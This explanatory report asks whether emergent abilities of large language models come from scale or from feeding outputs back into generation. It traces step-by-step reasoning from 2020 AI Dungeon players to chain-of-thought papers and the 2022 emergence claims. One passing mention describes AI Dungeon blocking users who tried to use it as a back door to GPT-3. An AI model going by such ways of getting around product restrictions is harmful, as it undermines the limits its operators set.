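# Emergent behaviours in large language models, and whether they came with scale or with feeding outputs back into generation

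## How a language model generates text, and four meanings of "emergent"

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict how text continues. "Emergent" usually describes things a model does that its developers did not build in and often did not expect, such as adding numbers, picking up a pattern from a few examples, or sliding into endless repetition. Researchers trace these behaviours to two sources, scale and feedback. Scale is the size of the training run. Feedback occurs because a model produces text a little at a time and each piece goes back in as input for the next, so a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the same network. The two are easy to confuse because newer models tend to be larger and also to write more before they answer.

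### Tokens and the forward pass

Models handle text in tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which splits into "high" and "est". Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the list of tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the list reaches a chosen size. The list used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 50,257 entries.

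A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It takes in tokens and estimates, for every entry in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The input goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 96 layers. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (the parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it needs about 350 billion operations per token. If a problem needs more computation than one pass provides, the model has to generate more tokens.

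Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the forward pass of a network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, and that the randomness of chatbots comes mostly from settings that control how a token is chosen afterwards. The program around the network can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A "temperature" setting controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens, and other settings exclude unlikely tokens.

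Then comes the step on which half of this subject depends. The program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, illustrate this with a four-word answer, treating each word as one token for simplicity:

| Pass | Input | Token produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is gravity? | Downward |
| 2 | What is gravity? Downward | force |
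| 3 | What is gravity? Downward force | on |
| 4 | What is gravity? Downward force on | objects. |
| 5 | What is gravity? Downward force on objects. | (a marker that ends the answer) |

This is called autoregressive generation. By pass 3, the word "force" is part of the input, just like the question, and no later pass can delete it. If the model had drawn "Upward" in pass 1, the remaining passes would have had to continue from that word.

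Initial training uses the same kind of prediction without the loop. The network predicts each token of a human-written document from the real tokens before it, never from its own guesses, and the document supplies the correct answer. A model that has had only this training, such as GPT-3, is a base model, and it first runs on its own output when somebody uses it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the early use of such models as "intelligent autocomplete". Today's assistants are base models that have gone through further stages, usually instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good replies) and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning puts the loop inside training, because the model generates answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely.

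### Where the output can return

Within a single answer, the model feeds its output back one token at a time, as in the table. A four-word answer about gravity gains little from this. A longer answer can include intermediate work, such as a sum carried out column by column or a first attempt that the next sentence corrects, and later tokens can then depend on those earlier results.

Outputs are also fed back between turns. The network keeps nothing from one call to the next (van Duijn and colleagues use the term "memory-less functions"), so a chat program puts the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, into the input for each new reply. Agents work in a similar way. An agent is a language model plus code that calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions it proposes and adds the results to its input. Those results are new information that the model did not write, so agents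 are not a clear case of a model using its own output. An agent that succeeds at its fortieth step may have succeeded because it reread its own notes or because it received an error message from a program it ran.

A model's output can also end up in the training data of later models, where it changes their weights and can degrade the models ("model collapse"). This report does not cover that effect because it involves feeding outputs back into training, not generation.

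Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 by placing solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, before a new problem. The model often picked up the task without any change to its weights. They called this in-context learning and located it within the forward pass. People had written the examples, so the prompt did not feed the model's own output back to it.

### Scoring an answer and writing one

There are two ways to find out whether a model can answer the question about gravity. Testers can let it write, which takes the five passes above. Or they can supply the answer themselves and measure how probable the model makes it, which takes one pass, because a forward pass yields a prediction at every position of its input and not only at the end. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the procedure. Join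 the question *x* to the answer *y*, run the network once, look up the log-probability of each answer token given everything before it, and add them up:

log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

For a multiple-choice question, the tester does this for every option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the sum, which favours short options, so testers often divide the sum by the option's length.

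The formula does contain the earlier tokens of the answer, but they aren't feedback because they come from the test, not from the model. The model has had no opportunity to generate any text and use it.

When a task has a one-token answer, such as yes or no or the letter of an option, the model produces it in a single pass, without feeding any output back. If small models do no better than chance on such a task and large ones suddenly do well, feedback cannot be the reason. A jump on a task with long written answers may come from scale, feedback or both. Separating them requires running the same models on the same task with and without letting them write before they answer.

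Short answers of several tokens, like the digits of a sum, fall in between. Biderman and colleagues show that one pass is enough to check whether greedy decoding would reproduce a given answer exactly, by testing whether each token of the answer is the most probable one at its position. So when a model answers directly, without writing out intermediate steps, the loop can contribute only a little, by letting later digits depend on earlier ones.

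Hangya and colleagues tested eight open base models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, saved at successive points in training, on the same tasks in multiple-choice and written-answer form. Multiple-choice scores followed written-answer scores fairly well as training went on, with an average correlation within a model of 0.71 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.87 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. The raw probability of the correct answer was much less reliable. Its correlation with written-answer scores was 0.81 on GSM8K but −0.58 on TriviaQA, where it tended to fall as the models' answers improved. Even the high correlations show only that the scores rose together, not that they were similar. Picking the right answer out of four is easier than producing it, so a model may be able to pick it long before it can produce it.

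Many companies that sell access to their models do not expose the probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues complain, so outsiders can only test those models by having them generate text. Probability scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while exact match, which gives credit only if the whole output equals the target, is standard after the later stages. Much of the evidence on base models therefore comes from tests without feedback, while much of the evidence on finished assistants comes from tests with it. Comparing the two groups means changing the training, the scoring method and the use of feedback all at once.

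### Scale and next-token loss

Researchers measure the scale of a training run by the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D*, and the computation *C*, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

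Loss, the average of −log P over the tokens that came next in held-out text, improves most predictably with scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that with enough data it follows a power law, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a fitted constant. Each doubling of the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. Later work uses L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is a floor that scaling cannot remove. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits without the floor badly underestimate the exponents, and that even this two-variable formula often fits poorly.

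The loss is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to text it did not generate, so scaling laws describe forward passes and do not cover what happens when a model runs on its own output. The loss is also an average over every kind of token, so an ability that decides only one token in ten thousand could appear suddenly and barely change it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes in an explainer that prediction of text improves smoothly with scale, while performance on individual tasks is "more choppy".

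### Four senses of "emergent"

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the word "emergent" to the philosopher George Henry Lewes in 1877, and its modern scientific use to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". In complexity science, a system has emergent properties when a compact higher-level description is enough to predict it (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025, *Large Language Models and Emergence*). Fluid dynamics, for example, uses bulk quantities such as pressure and ignores individual molecules. Emergent properties in this sense need not appear suddenly. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) uses a looser criterion, behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts. By that standard, nearly everything a neural network learns is emergent.

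Most writers on language models use "emergent" more narrowly, though not all in the same way. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims in the field, found at least four meanings: an ability that nobody trained for; an ability learned from the training data, which is close to the opposite; an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack; and an ability of that third kind that also appears sharply and unpredictably. They doubt that anyone has shown an ability to have no basis in the training data, because no method exists for tracing an output back to everything in the data that might have supported it. Their objection is fair, but it concerns where an ability comes from. Separating the effects of scale from those of feedback requires sorting behaviours by the condition under which they appear.

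A behaviour can appear with scale. Researchers give the same task to a series of models of increasing size, and the small models do no better than chance while the large ones do. The much-cited 2022 definition uses this sense, calling an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. These series often have large gaps between sizes. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3, of which the two largest had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Rogers and Luccioni suspect that many sudden improvements would look gradual if researchers tested more sizes in between.

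It can also appear suddenly during training, in one model whose size never changes. The best-known case is "grokking", which OpenAI researchers described in 2022. A network memorises its training examples, stays near chance on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly begins to get the new ones right. Havlík treats this as separate from jumps with scale, since only the amount of training grew. The distinction is not exact, because longer training also uses more computation.

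Some abilities appear on elicitation, when a different prompt or format brings them out of an unchanged model. Biderman and colleagues tested the base model GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC Challenge, a set of mostly four-option questions. With lettered options, where the model had to favour the right letter, it scored 26.6%, about what guessing would give. It scored 38.0% when they scored the text of the answers instead. Mistral-7B did better with the letters, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% on the answer texts. A tester who used only one format would have badly underestimated one of the models. Both formats were scored using the probabilities the model assigned to the answers, so feedback played no part.

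Finally, a behaviour may appear only after outputs have been fed back into the model many times. Holtzman and colleagues mention text that eventually gets stuck repeating itself. One forward pass yields only one set of probabilities, so it cannot show repetition. The tendency must be in the weights, but it takes many passes to see it. Berti and colleagues cite a collective version, in which groups of agents that exchange messages settle on shared conventions.

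One behaviour can fit several of these senses. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% when Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank and included several solved examples. The same change lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%. The new prompt therefore elicited better performance only at sufficient scale, and on a task where the answer is a single word. Havlík argues on such grounds that the various definitions don't compete but describe different sides of one process. He may be right, but an experiment still has to vary one thing at a time.

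The question is whether a large enough model would show a given "emergent" behaviour in a single forward pass, or whether the model's output must be fed back as input. If it must, two further questions are whether feeding output back also helps small models, and whether the ability was already present, in a smaller model or earlier in training, before anyone found a prompt that revealed it.

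## How users and researchers found step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3, 2019 to early 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford and colleagues tested it on tasks it had not been trained to do. They got rough summaries by typing "TL;DR:" after an article. On factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the largest version answered only 4.1% correctly and the smallest under 1%.

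Users found GPT-2 hard to steer in longer texts. In *GPT 3*, the independent writer Gwern (2020) described starting a poem, only for the model to switch after a few lines to a news article about Donald Trump. To get a particular kind of text reliably, users had to fine-tune GPT-2 on examples of it. Gwern read 50 to 100 of its poems to find one worth showing. In mid-2020, OpenAI gave a limited group of users access to GPT-3, which was 116 times larger. Gwern then had to read only three to five poems to find a good one, and the model needed no fine-tuning. The difference is large, though it reflects one reader's taste and not a benchmark. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admits expecting diminishing returns from such an increase in size.

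### What the GPT-3 paper measured

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems in plain text and had it answer at once. Each test had 2,000 random problems, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. The full 175-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

| Task | No examples | 50 solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.4% |
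| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |
| Three one-digit numbers, two operations | 9.8% | 21.3% |

The next model down, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and other arithmetic problems less than 10% of the time. So arithmetic seemed to have come with scale. Memorisation does not explain this well, because Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17. They also noticed that many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was calculating rather than recalling answers.

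GPT-3 got two-digit multiplication wrong seven times out of ten, although for a child with a pencil it is not much harder than three-digit addition. The child writes down partial products and adds them, but GPT-3 had to start with the leading digit of the answer. That digit can depend on carries from all the others, so GPT-3 had to do nearly the whole calculation in the first forward pass.

Part of GPT-3's weakness in arithmetic came from byte-pair encoding, which cuts long numbers into irregular chunks. Gwern found that arithmetic improved "enormously" when the numbers contained commas.

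### AI Dungeon, July 2020

Many people first used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure from the company Latitude in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The game's paid "Dragon" mode ran on a version of GPT-3. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, players and early users of OpenAI's programming interface found in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic problems, including multiplication, when asked for the answer, but could solve them when a character in the story worked through them aloud.

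Gwern's *inner monologue (AI)* directory preserves early examples of users getting GPT-3 to reason step by step. The oldest are anonymous screenshots from the video-game board of 4chan, an image forum. In one, players question Holo, a wolf-girl from an anime series, and in another they question a character from a visual novel. On 17 July a Twitter user called kleptid reported that the method seemed to work, and then that GPT-3 could also be taught to loop through candidate answers and check each one. A Hacker News commenter had GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses.

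Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) gives a fuller record from the same year. Robertson tried to get AI Dungeon's GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers using two copies of the model. The first copy named the first number in the list and wrote out the remaining numbers, while the second kept a running total. Given 9, 3, 4 and 5, the first copy split off the 9 and the second added it to zero. Repeating this with the other numbers gave totals of 12, 16 and finally 21. Robertson transferred the results between the copies by hand, and twice had to ask for a new reply because the model had gone off topic.

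The model did less well with larger numbers. When Robertson asked for 455 plus 38 and reminded it to carry, it answered 483 and wrote that it had remembered to carry this time. Robertson pointed out that 8 plus 5 is 13 and that the answer should be 493. The model got the next two sums right, 278 plus 56 and 245 plus 76. Then it worked through 115 plus 23 digit by digit, carried a 1 when there was nothing to carry, and got 1241.

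The transcript is weak evidence because Robertson chose the method, corrected the mistakes and decided which replies to discard. One commenter remarked that in demonstrations like this the human does much of the work by putting it into the context. Another pasted in Robertson's opening question and got nothing comparable. That may be because, according to Gwern, AI Dungeon answered the first custom prompt of a game with GPT-2 to stop people from using it as a back door to GPT-3.

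None of the players reported how often the trick failed. Still, several people had independently got correct sums from a model that was poor at producing them directly, and the model's weights were the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

Gwern's explanation in 2020 was that a model can do only limited computation in one forward pass, and writing down the steps spreads the work over many passes. The later essay adds a reason why GPT-3 did not write down the steps unless asked. People who post sums on the web rarely show their working, and a base model continues text the way such text usually continues, so it goes straight to an answer without the steps it needs to calculate it.

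### A reason before the answer

Latitude's own staff found the method in a different way. The GPT-3 paper had reported a score no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences ("carry your camping gear", "sound carries well over water"). *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (Latitude, 2021) reports that in the summer of 2020 one of the company's researchers got GPT-3 above chance on both this test and a test of whether one statement contradicts another, by having it rephrase the input first. The researcher added a line giving a reason between the input and output of each solved example in the prompt. GPT-3 then wrote its own reason for the new case before answering.

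Latitude used this to build bots that scored players' moves. One of them, SantaBot, first commented on whether a move had spread Christmas cheer, then awarded or deducted points. The comments were so entertaining that Latitude showed them to the players.

Word in Context requires only a yes or no, so feeding output back can help only if the model writes something before it answers. People wrote the reasons in the examples, and these also served as instructions for approaching the task. Latitude's comparison therefore doesn't show whether GPT-3 gained from rereading its own reason or from the better instructions. The post gives no scores, and its only claim about scale is that the largest GPT-3 could manage more steps than a smaller version.

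### Scratchpads and chain of thought

Academic groups then reached the same idea, more than once, and measured its effect. In November 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google and MIT published *Show Your Work*, in which they trained models to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad". For addition, the scratchpad worked through the columns from right to left, recording each digit and carry. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. With a scratchpad, the larger models could extend the procedure to the longer numbers, while models trained to answer directly could not. On a second task, evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised the score of fine-tuned models from 31.8% to 50.7%.

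Jason Wei and colleagues at Google elicited step-by-step reasoning without further training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), they put eight worked examples before each problem, with the reasoning written out in ordinary sentences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding the reasoning to otherwise identical examples raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%.

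To see how much that was: in 2021 OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 on such problems and added a second model to check its attempts. Its announcement, excerpted in Gwern's directory, gives that system 55%, on problems where a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. PaLM passed the specialised system on the strength of a page of text. (Small models gained little or nothing from the same page.)

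Wei and colleagues also ran the controls that Latitude had not. They used LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 14.3% with a chain of thought. When they moved the reasoning in the examples to after the answer, so that the model still saw the human explanations but answered before writing its own, it scored 6.1%. When they had it write a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra forward passes but nothing useful to read back, it scored 6.4%.

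Those two numbers matter more for the question of feedback than the PaLM result does. Better instructions could not have been the main cause, because then the explanations would have helped whether they came before or after the answer. Extra passes alone were not enough, at least for a model that nobody had trained to use them. The model did better when it wrote useful content before the answer and then took that content in as input. However, LaMDA was weak on this test, and a rise of eight points is a modest basis for a general rule.

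In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt as well. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then fed the question and the model's text back to it with a request for the final answer. They mainly used a version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On MultiArith, a set of simpler word problems, the model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

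| Study | Model | Test | How the steps were obtained | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | fine-tuned model | polynomials | training | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Nye and colleagues | untuned model | polynomials | solved examples | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | LaMDA 137B | GSM8K | eight examples | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM 540B | GSM8K | eight examples | 17.9% | 56.9% |
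| Kojima and colleagues | InstructGPT | GSM8K | one sentence | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | PaLM 540B | GSM8K | one sentence | 12.5% | 43.0% |

The wording of the added sentence mattered. With "Don't think. Just feel.", InstructGPT scored 18.8% on MultiArith, about the same as with no added sentence. Instruction training, which could have included worked solutions, is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the effect, because PaLM, a base model, gained about as much (last row of the table).

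### Who was first

In April 2026, *The Atlantic* published "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'" by staff writer Alex Reisner. He argues that what the AI industry calls reasoning in chatbots is copied from a trick that gamers on 4chan came up with in 2020.

He has a good case on the dates. The players' posts came sixteen months before *Show Your Work* and a year and a half before Wei and colleagues' paper, and Gwern was publicising the Holo dialogues in 2020. The all-purpose opening sentence also had a forerunner in Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), which suggested starting an answer with a promise to solve the problem by splitting it into steps.

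The word "invented" is harder to defend. Gwern's own directory includes a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues, *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, on training a network to solve algebra problems and explain them in words. The idea of having a network write out its reasoning is therefore older than GPT-3. The players discovered that a general text predictor could already do this, without being trained to, when the story required it. The dates also don't show that the academic groups copied anyone. Gwern describes the later work as repeated rediscovery, as one would expect of a trick that works and that anyone with access can stumble on.

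The dispute also has little bearing on what today's reasoning models can do. Companies now train models with reinforcement learning on long written solutions, and only experiments can show whether that adds anything to what the base model had.

OpenAI, which built GPT-3, tested it on dozens of tasks and published a table in which it failed at two-digit multiplication. Within two months, people playing a game had found a way around failures of that kind. Gwern stresses that nobody predicted this. OpenAI's results showed only what GPT-3 could do when answering in the format OpenAI had tried.

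### Long rollouts, Loom and "Simulators"

Some users were more interested in what a base model writes if left running than in getting answers from it. In early 2021, the pseudonymous researcher Janus built a tool for this called Loom, which displays a text as a tree. At any point the user can generate several continuations, follow one, and later return to the fork to follow another. Somebody who does this for hundreds of hours sees how much a story's opening determines the rest, and how much a single unlucky word can change it.

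Janus set out the conclusions in "Simulators", a September 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay distinguishes the model, which Janus calls a simulator, from the characters and situations in its text, which Janus calls simulacra. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens in a room but do not share the aims of the people in it. A model trained on prediction can likewise produce a liar, a mathematician or a fool, depending on what the text so far makes likely, without being any of them.

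This gives a plausible account of Holo. If the text so far contains a clever character who has been asked to explain her working, the likely continuation is an explanation. Gwern had observed that a heading announcing a new essay by Gwern Branwen was enough to get a convincing imitation, and advised against typing errors in prompts because GPT-3 might continue the text as though an idiot had written it. On this view, GPT-3 may give a wrong answer because the character would, but that doesn't mean every wrong answer has this cause. "Simulators" offers no test for telling an error the model was imitating from one it could not avoid.

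The evidence behind the essay is also hard to check. Loom users choose which branches to continue. Picking one of four continuations adds up to two bits of information to the text, so fifty choices can add up to a hundred bits from a person with an eye for interesting prose. Heavy users' reports about the range of things a base model can produce are credible because these users went looking for them. The reports are a poor guide to how often a model produces those things unaided, or to the patterns that unattended runs settle into.

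Nostalgebraist, another experienced user, who ran a popular Tumblr bot built on these models, was more pessimistic, arguing in "larger language models may disappoint you" (2021) that further scaling might not bring the improvements people expected. A model can get steadily better at predicting text without its writing improving in the ways readers care about.

Janus replied that some of the disappointment comes from sampling, which turns a guess into fixed context. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to the right name for a character's home town and 30% to a wrong one. That uncertainty is reasonable, but the text shows only the name that was sampled. Three times in ten, the model will have to continue a story that already contains the wrong name, and the most likely continuation of a confidently stated mistake often contains more such mistakes.

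Janus describes the mechanism correctly, but feedback can cause failures as well as successes. Written arithmetic works because a carried digit stays fixed once it is on the page, so later passes can rely on it. A wrong digit stays fixed too, which is how Robertson's model got from a nonexistent carry to 1241. Janus's reply also does not address nostalgebraist's doubt about scaling itself.

### What sampling can and cannot prove

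Gwern summed up the experience of 2020 this way: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A failure shows only that a particular prompt didn't work. Similarly, a sulking child can easily score below their ability on an intelligence test but can hardly score above it by accident.

Several results suggested that early tests had understated what GPT-3 could do. On Word in Context, GPT-3 had scored at chance with the prompt used by Brown and colleagues, but Gwern reports scores above 70% from better prompts. On French-to-English translation, Reynolds and McDonell found that the ten examples in Brown and colleagues' prompt had made the results worse than a two-line format with no examples. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, had collected questions that defeated AI Dungeon. When Douglas Summers-Stay put those questions to GPT-3 directly, it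 solved half of them.

Even so, the first half of the maxim, that sampling proves presence, holds only if the tester has not supplied the answer or kept sampling until it turned up. Someone who guesses with probability *p* of being right, and gets *k* tries, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so five random guesses at a yes-or-no question have a 97% chance of including the right answer. One commenter under Robertson's post recommended asking again until the model produced a good answer and building the prompt out of such answers. This is a sensible way to write a prompt, but it doesn't measure an ability unless the tester then freezes the prompt and counts the results on new problems, as the academic papers did.

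The second half has the opposite weakness. No result could refute it, because testers could always try another prompt. They can still strengthen a negative result by checking the model's probabilities as well as the tokens sampled from them. Gwern did so with parity, the task of saying whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. GPT-3 split its probability almost exactly 50:50 between the two answers, however many solved examples the prompt contained. Noisy sampling can't have hidden the ability, because the probabilities showed no real preference for the correct answer.

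But even this result covers only a single forward pass. Parity is easy to compute one digit at a time by keeping a running note of odd or even, and Gwern's measurement does not rule out that GPT-3 could have done it that way. The same is true of the multiplication row in Brown and colleagues' table. Both are sound measurements of what the model could do without feedback, but people took them as measurements of its overall ability.

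### Was the ability missing from GPT-2?

Gwern holds that writing out steps did not help GPT-2, which would mean that the technique is not enough on its own. Gwern calls step-by-step reasoning an emergent capability of GPT-3 that earlier models lacked, and puts the threshold for ordinary dense models above 80 billion parameters. The suggested reason is that a small model fails to learn the procedure from the prompt and also makes too many errors in the individual steps for the procedure to help.

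That may well be right, but by Gwern's own maxim, failed prompts cannot establish it. The search was also uneven, since thousands of people played with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and far fewer were still trying to get GPT-2 to do arithmetic. Gwern notes elsewhere that optimising the prompt directly, instead of guessing at it, brought large gains even for GPT-2.

In the scratchpad experiments, Nye and colleagues' addition models were smaller than the largest GPT-2, yet some of them learned to use written steps through training. So a model of that size can carry out the procedure. GPT-2 seems not to have done so readily from a prompt alone, and having fewer parameters than GPT-3 may not be the only reason. GPT-3 also trained on far more text from a wider range of sources, and Gwern points out that GPT-2's training set contained no books.

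## The 2022 claim that abilities switch on at a certain scale

By early 2022 several companies had trained the same kind of model at many sizes, so researchers could plot an ability against scale. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, observed that loss falls so regularly with scale that a developer can calculate in advance what a given improvement will cost, which makes large models a safer investment. But they noted that nobody could predict which tasks the next model would be able to do.

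The group, at Anthropic, compared loss to a seasonal average and a single task to the weather on a given day, which is harder to predict. They gave three examples of sudden improvement:

- On three-digit addition, every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters scored under 1%. The 13-billion model scored 8% and the 175-billion model 80%.
- On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, DeepMind's Gopher models stayed under 30% at sizes below 6 billion parameters, where guessing gives 25%. The 280-billion model scored 60%.
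- With Google's program-writing models, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

The programming example is weak, since the score only doubled when the model size doubled. The other two are more striking, but Rogers and Luccioni's doubt about untested sizes applies to both. The Gopher family has an even wider gap than GPT-3's, with no models between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters.

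Ganguli and colleagues also pointed to surprises that testing more model sizes would not have revealed, because they depend on someone typing the right input. Players of AI Dungeon, for instance, got a model tuned for fantasy stories to discuss any topic they liked.

### The definition and the curves

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave emergence its usual definition and collected the known cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that on a plot the scores stay near chance up to a threshold and then rise well above it. Jason Wei, the lead author, had also led the chain-of-thought paper.

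Those additions matter because an ability that climbed slowly and steadily from zero would meet the one-line definition without any jump. Van Duijn and colleagues still gave that definition in 2026, alongside the objection that the jumps come from the scoring.

Wei and colleagues drew their curves from published results. Each point is a separate finished model from one of a few families, mainly GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The horizontal axis shows training compute and the vertical axis shows the task score, usually measured with a few solved examples in the prompt. Plotting parameters instead gives curves of much the same shape, because most developers had increased parameters and compute together, so the curves can't show which of the two mattered.

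These are the main cases with plain prompting, where the model sees the task and answers:

| Ability | Smallest model counted as having it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher 7.1B | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
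| Mapping concepts such as compass directions onto a grid described in text | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

A threshold here is the size of the smallest tested model that scored clearly above chance. A model can reach the threshold and still be bad at the task. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 counts as able to do three-digit arithmetic, although it got only 8% of the additions right. Chinchilla did well on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and a similar amount of training compute.

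Word in Context was Wei and colleagues' favourite example of scale overturning a pessimistic judgement. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed the task because of its architecture or training objective. PaLM, which has the same basic design, also failed at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion. But if Gwern's better prompts did get GPT-3 well above chance, the 540-billion threshold applies only to one way of prompting, and a model a third of the size already had the ability.

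Wei later published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The number is less impressive than it sounds, because 51 of the 137 are individual MMLU subjects, such as marketing and virology. Seven of those subjects emerge in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, where the average score over all subjects was still about chance, so the average hid some early progress. Another 67 are tasks from a single benchmark, BIG-bench, and 12 are ways of prompting or training a model rather than tasks.

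### Techniques that help only above a certain size

Those techniques fill the other half of the 2022 table. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it makes no difference, or hurts performance, until the model is large enough. In seven of the 13 rows in this half, the model writes out steps and then uses them. The selection below shows which techniques feed the model's own text back into its input.

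| Technique | Smallest model it helped | Training compute (FLOP) | Feeds back the model's own text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for eight-digit addition, with fine-tuning | LaMDA 40M | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | Yes |
| Chain of thought on mathematics word problems | LaMDA 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Majority vote over several chains of thought | LaMDA 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | FLAN 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ | No |
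| Asking the model whether its proposed answer is true | Anthropic 52B | 2.6 × 10²³ | Yes, the proposed answer |
| Chain of thought on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions | PaLM 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ | Yes |
| "Let's think step by step" | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Solved examples with explanations after the answers | Gopher 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ | No |

Chain-of-thought prompting first outperformed direct answering at about 10²³ FLOP, in models whose size Wei and colleagues round to 100 billion parameters. Smaller LaMDA models did no better when they wrote out steps than when they answered directly.

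This makes it hard to treat scale and feedback as rival explanations. Take the word problems. A small LaMDA gained nothing from writing steps, and the 137-billion LaMDA did poorly without them, so asking which of the two produced the improvement is like asking whether the length or the width of a field produced its area. What Wei and colleagues plotted is the benefit of feedback at each size:

gain(N) = score with written steps(N) − score without them(N)

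The threshold is the model size at which feeding a model's intermediate output back into generation begins to improve its answers.

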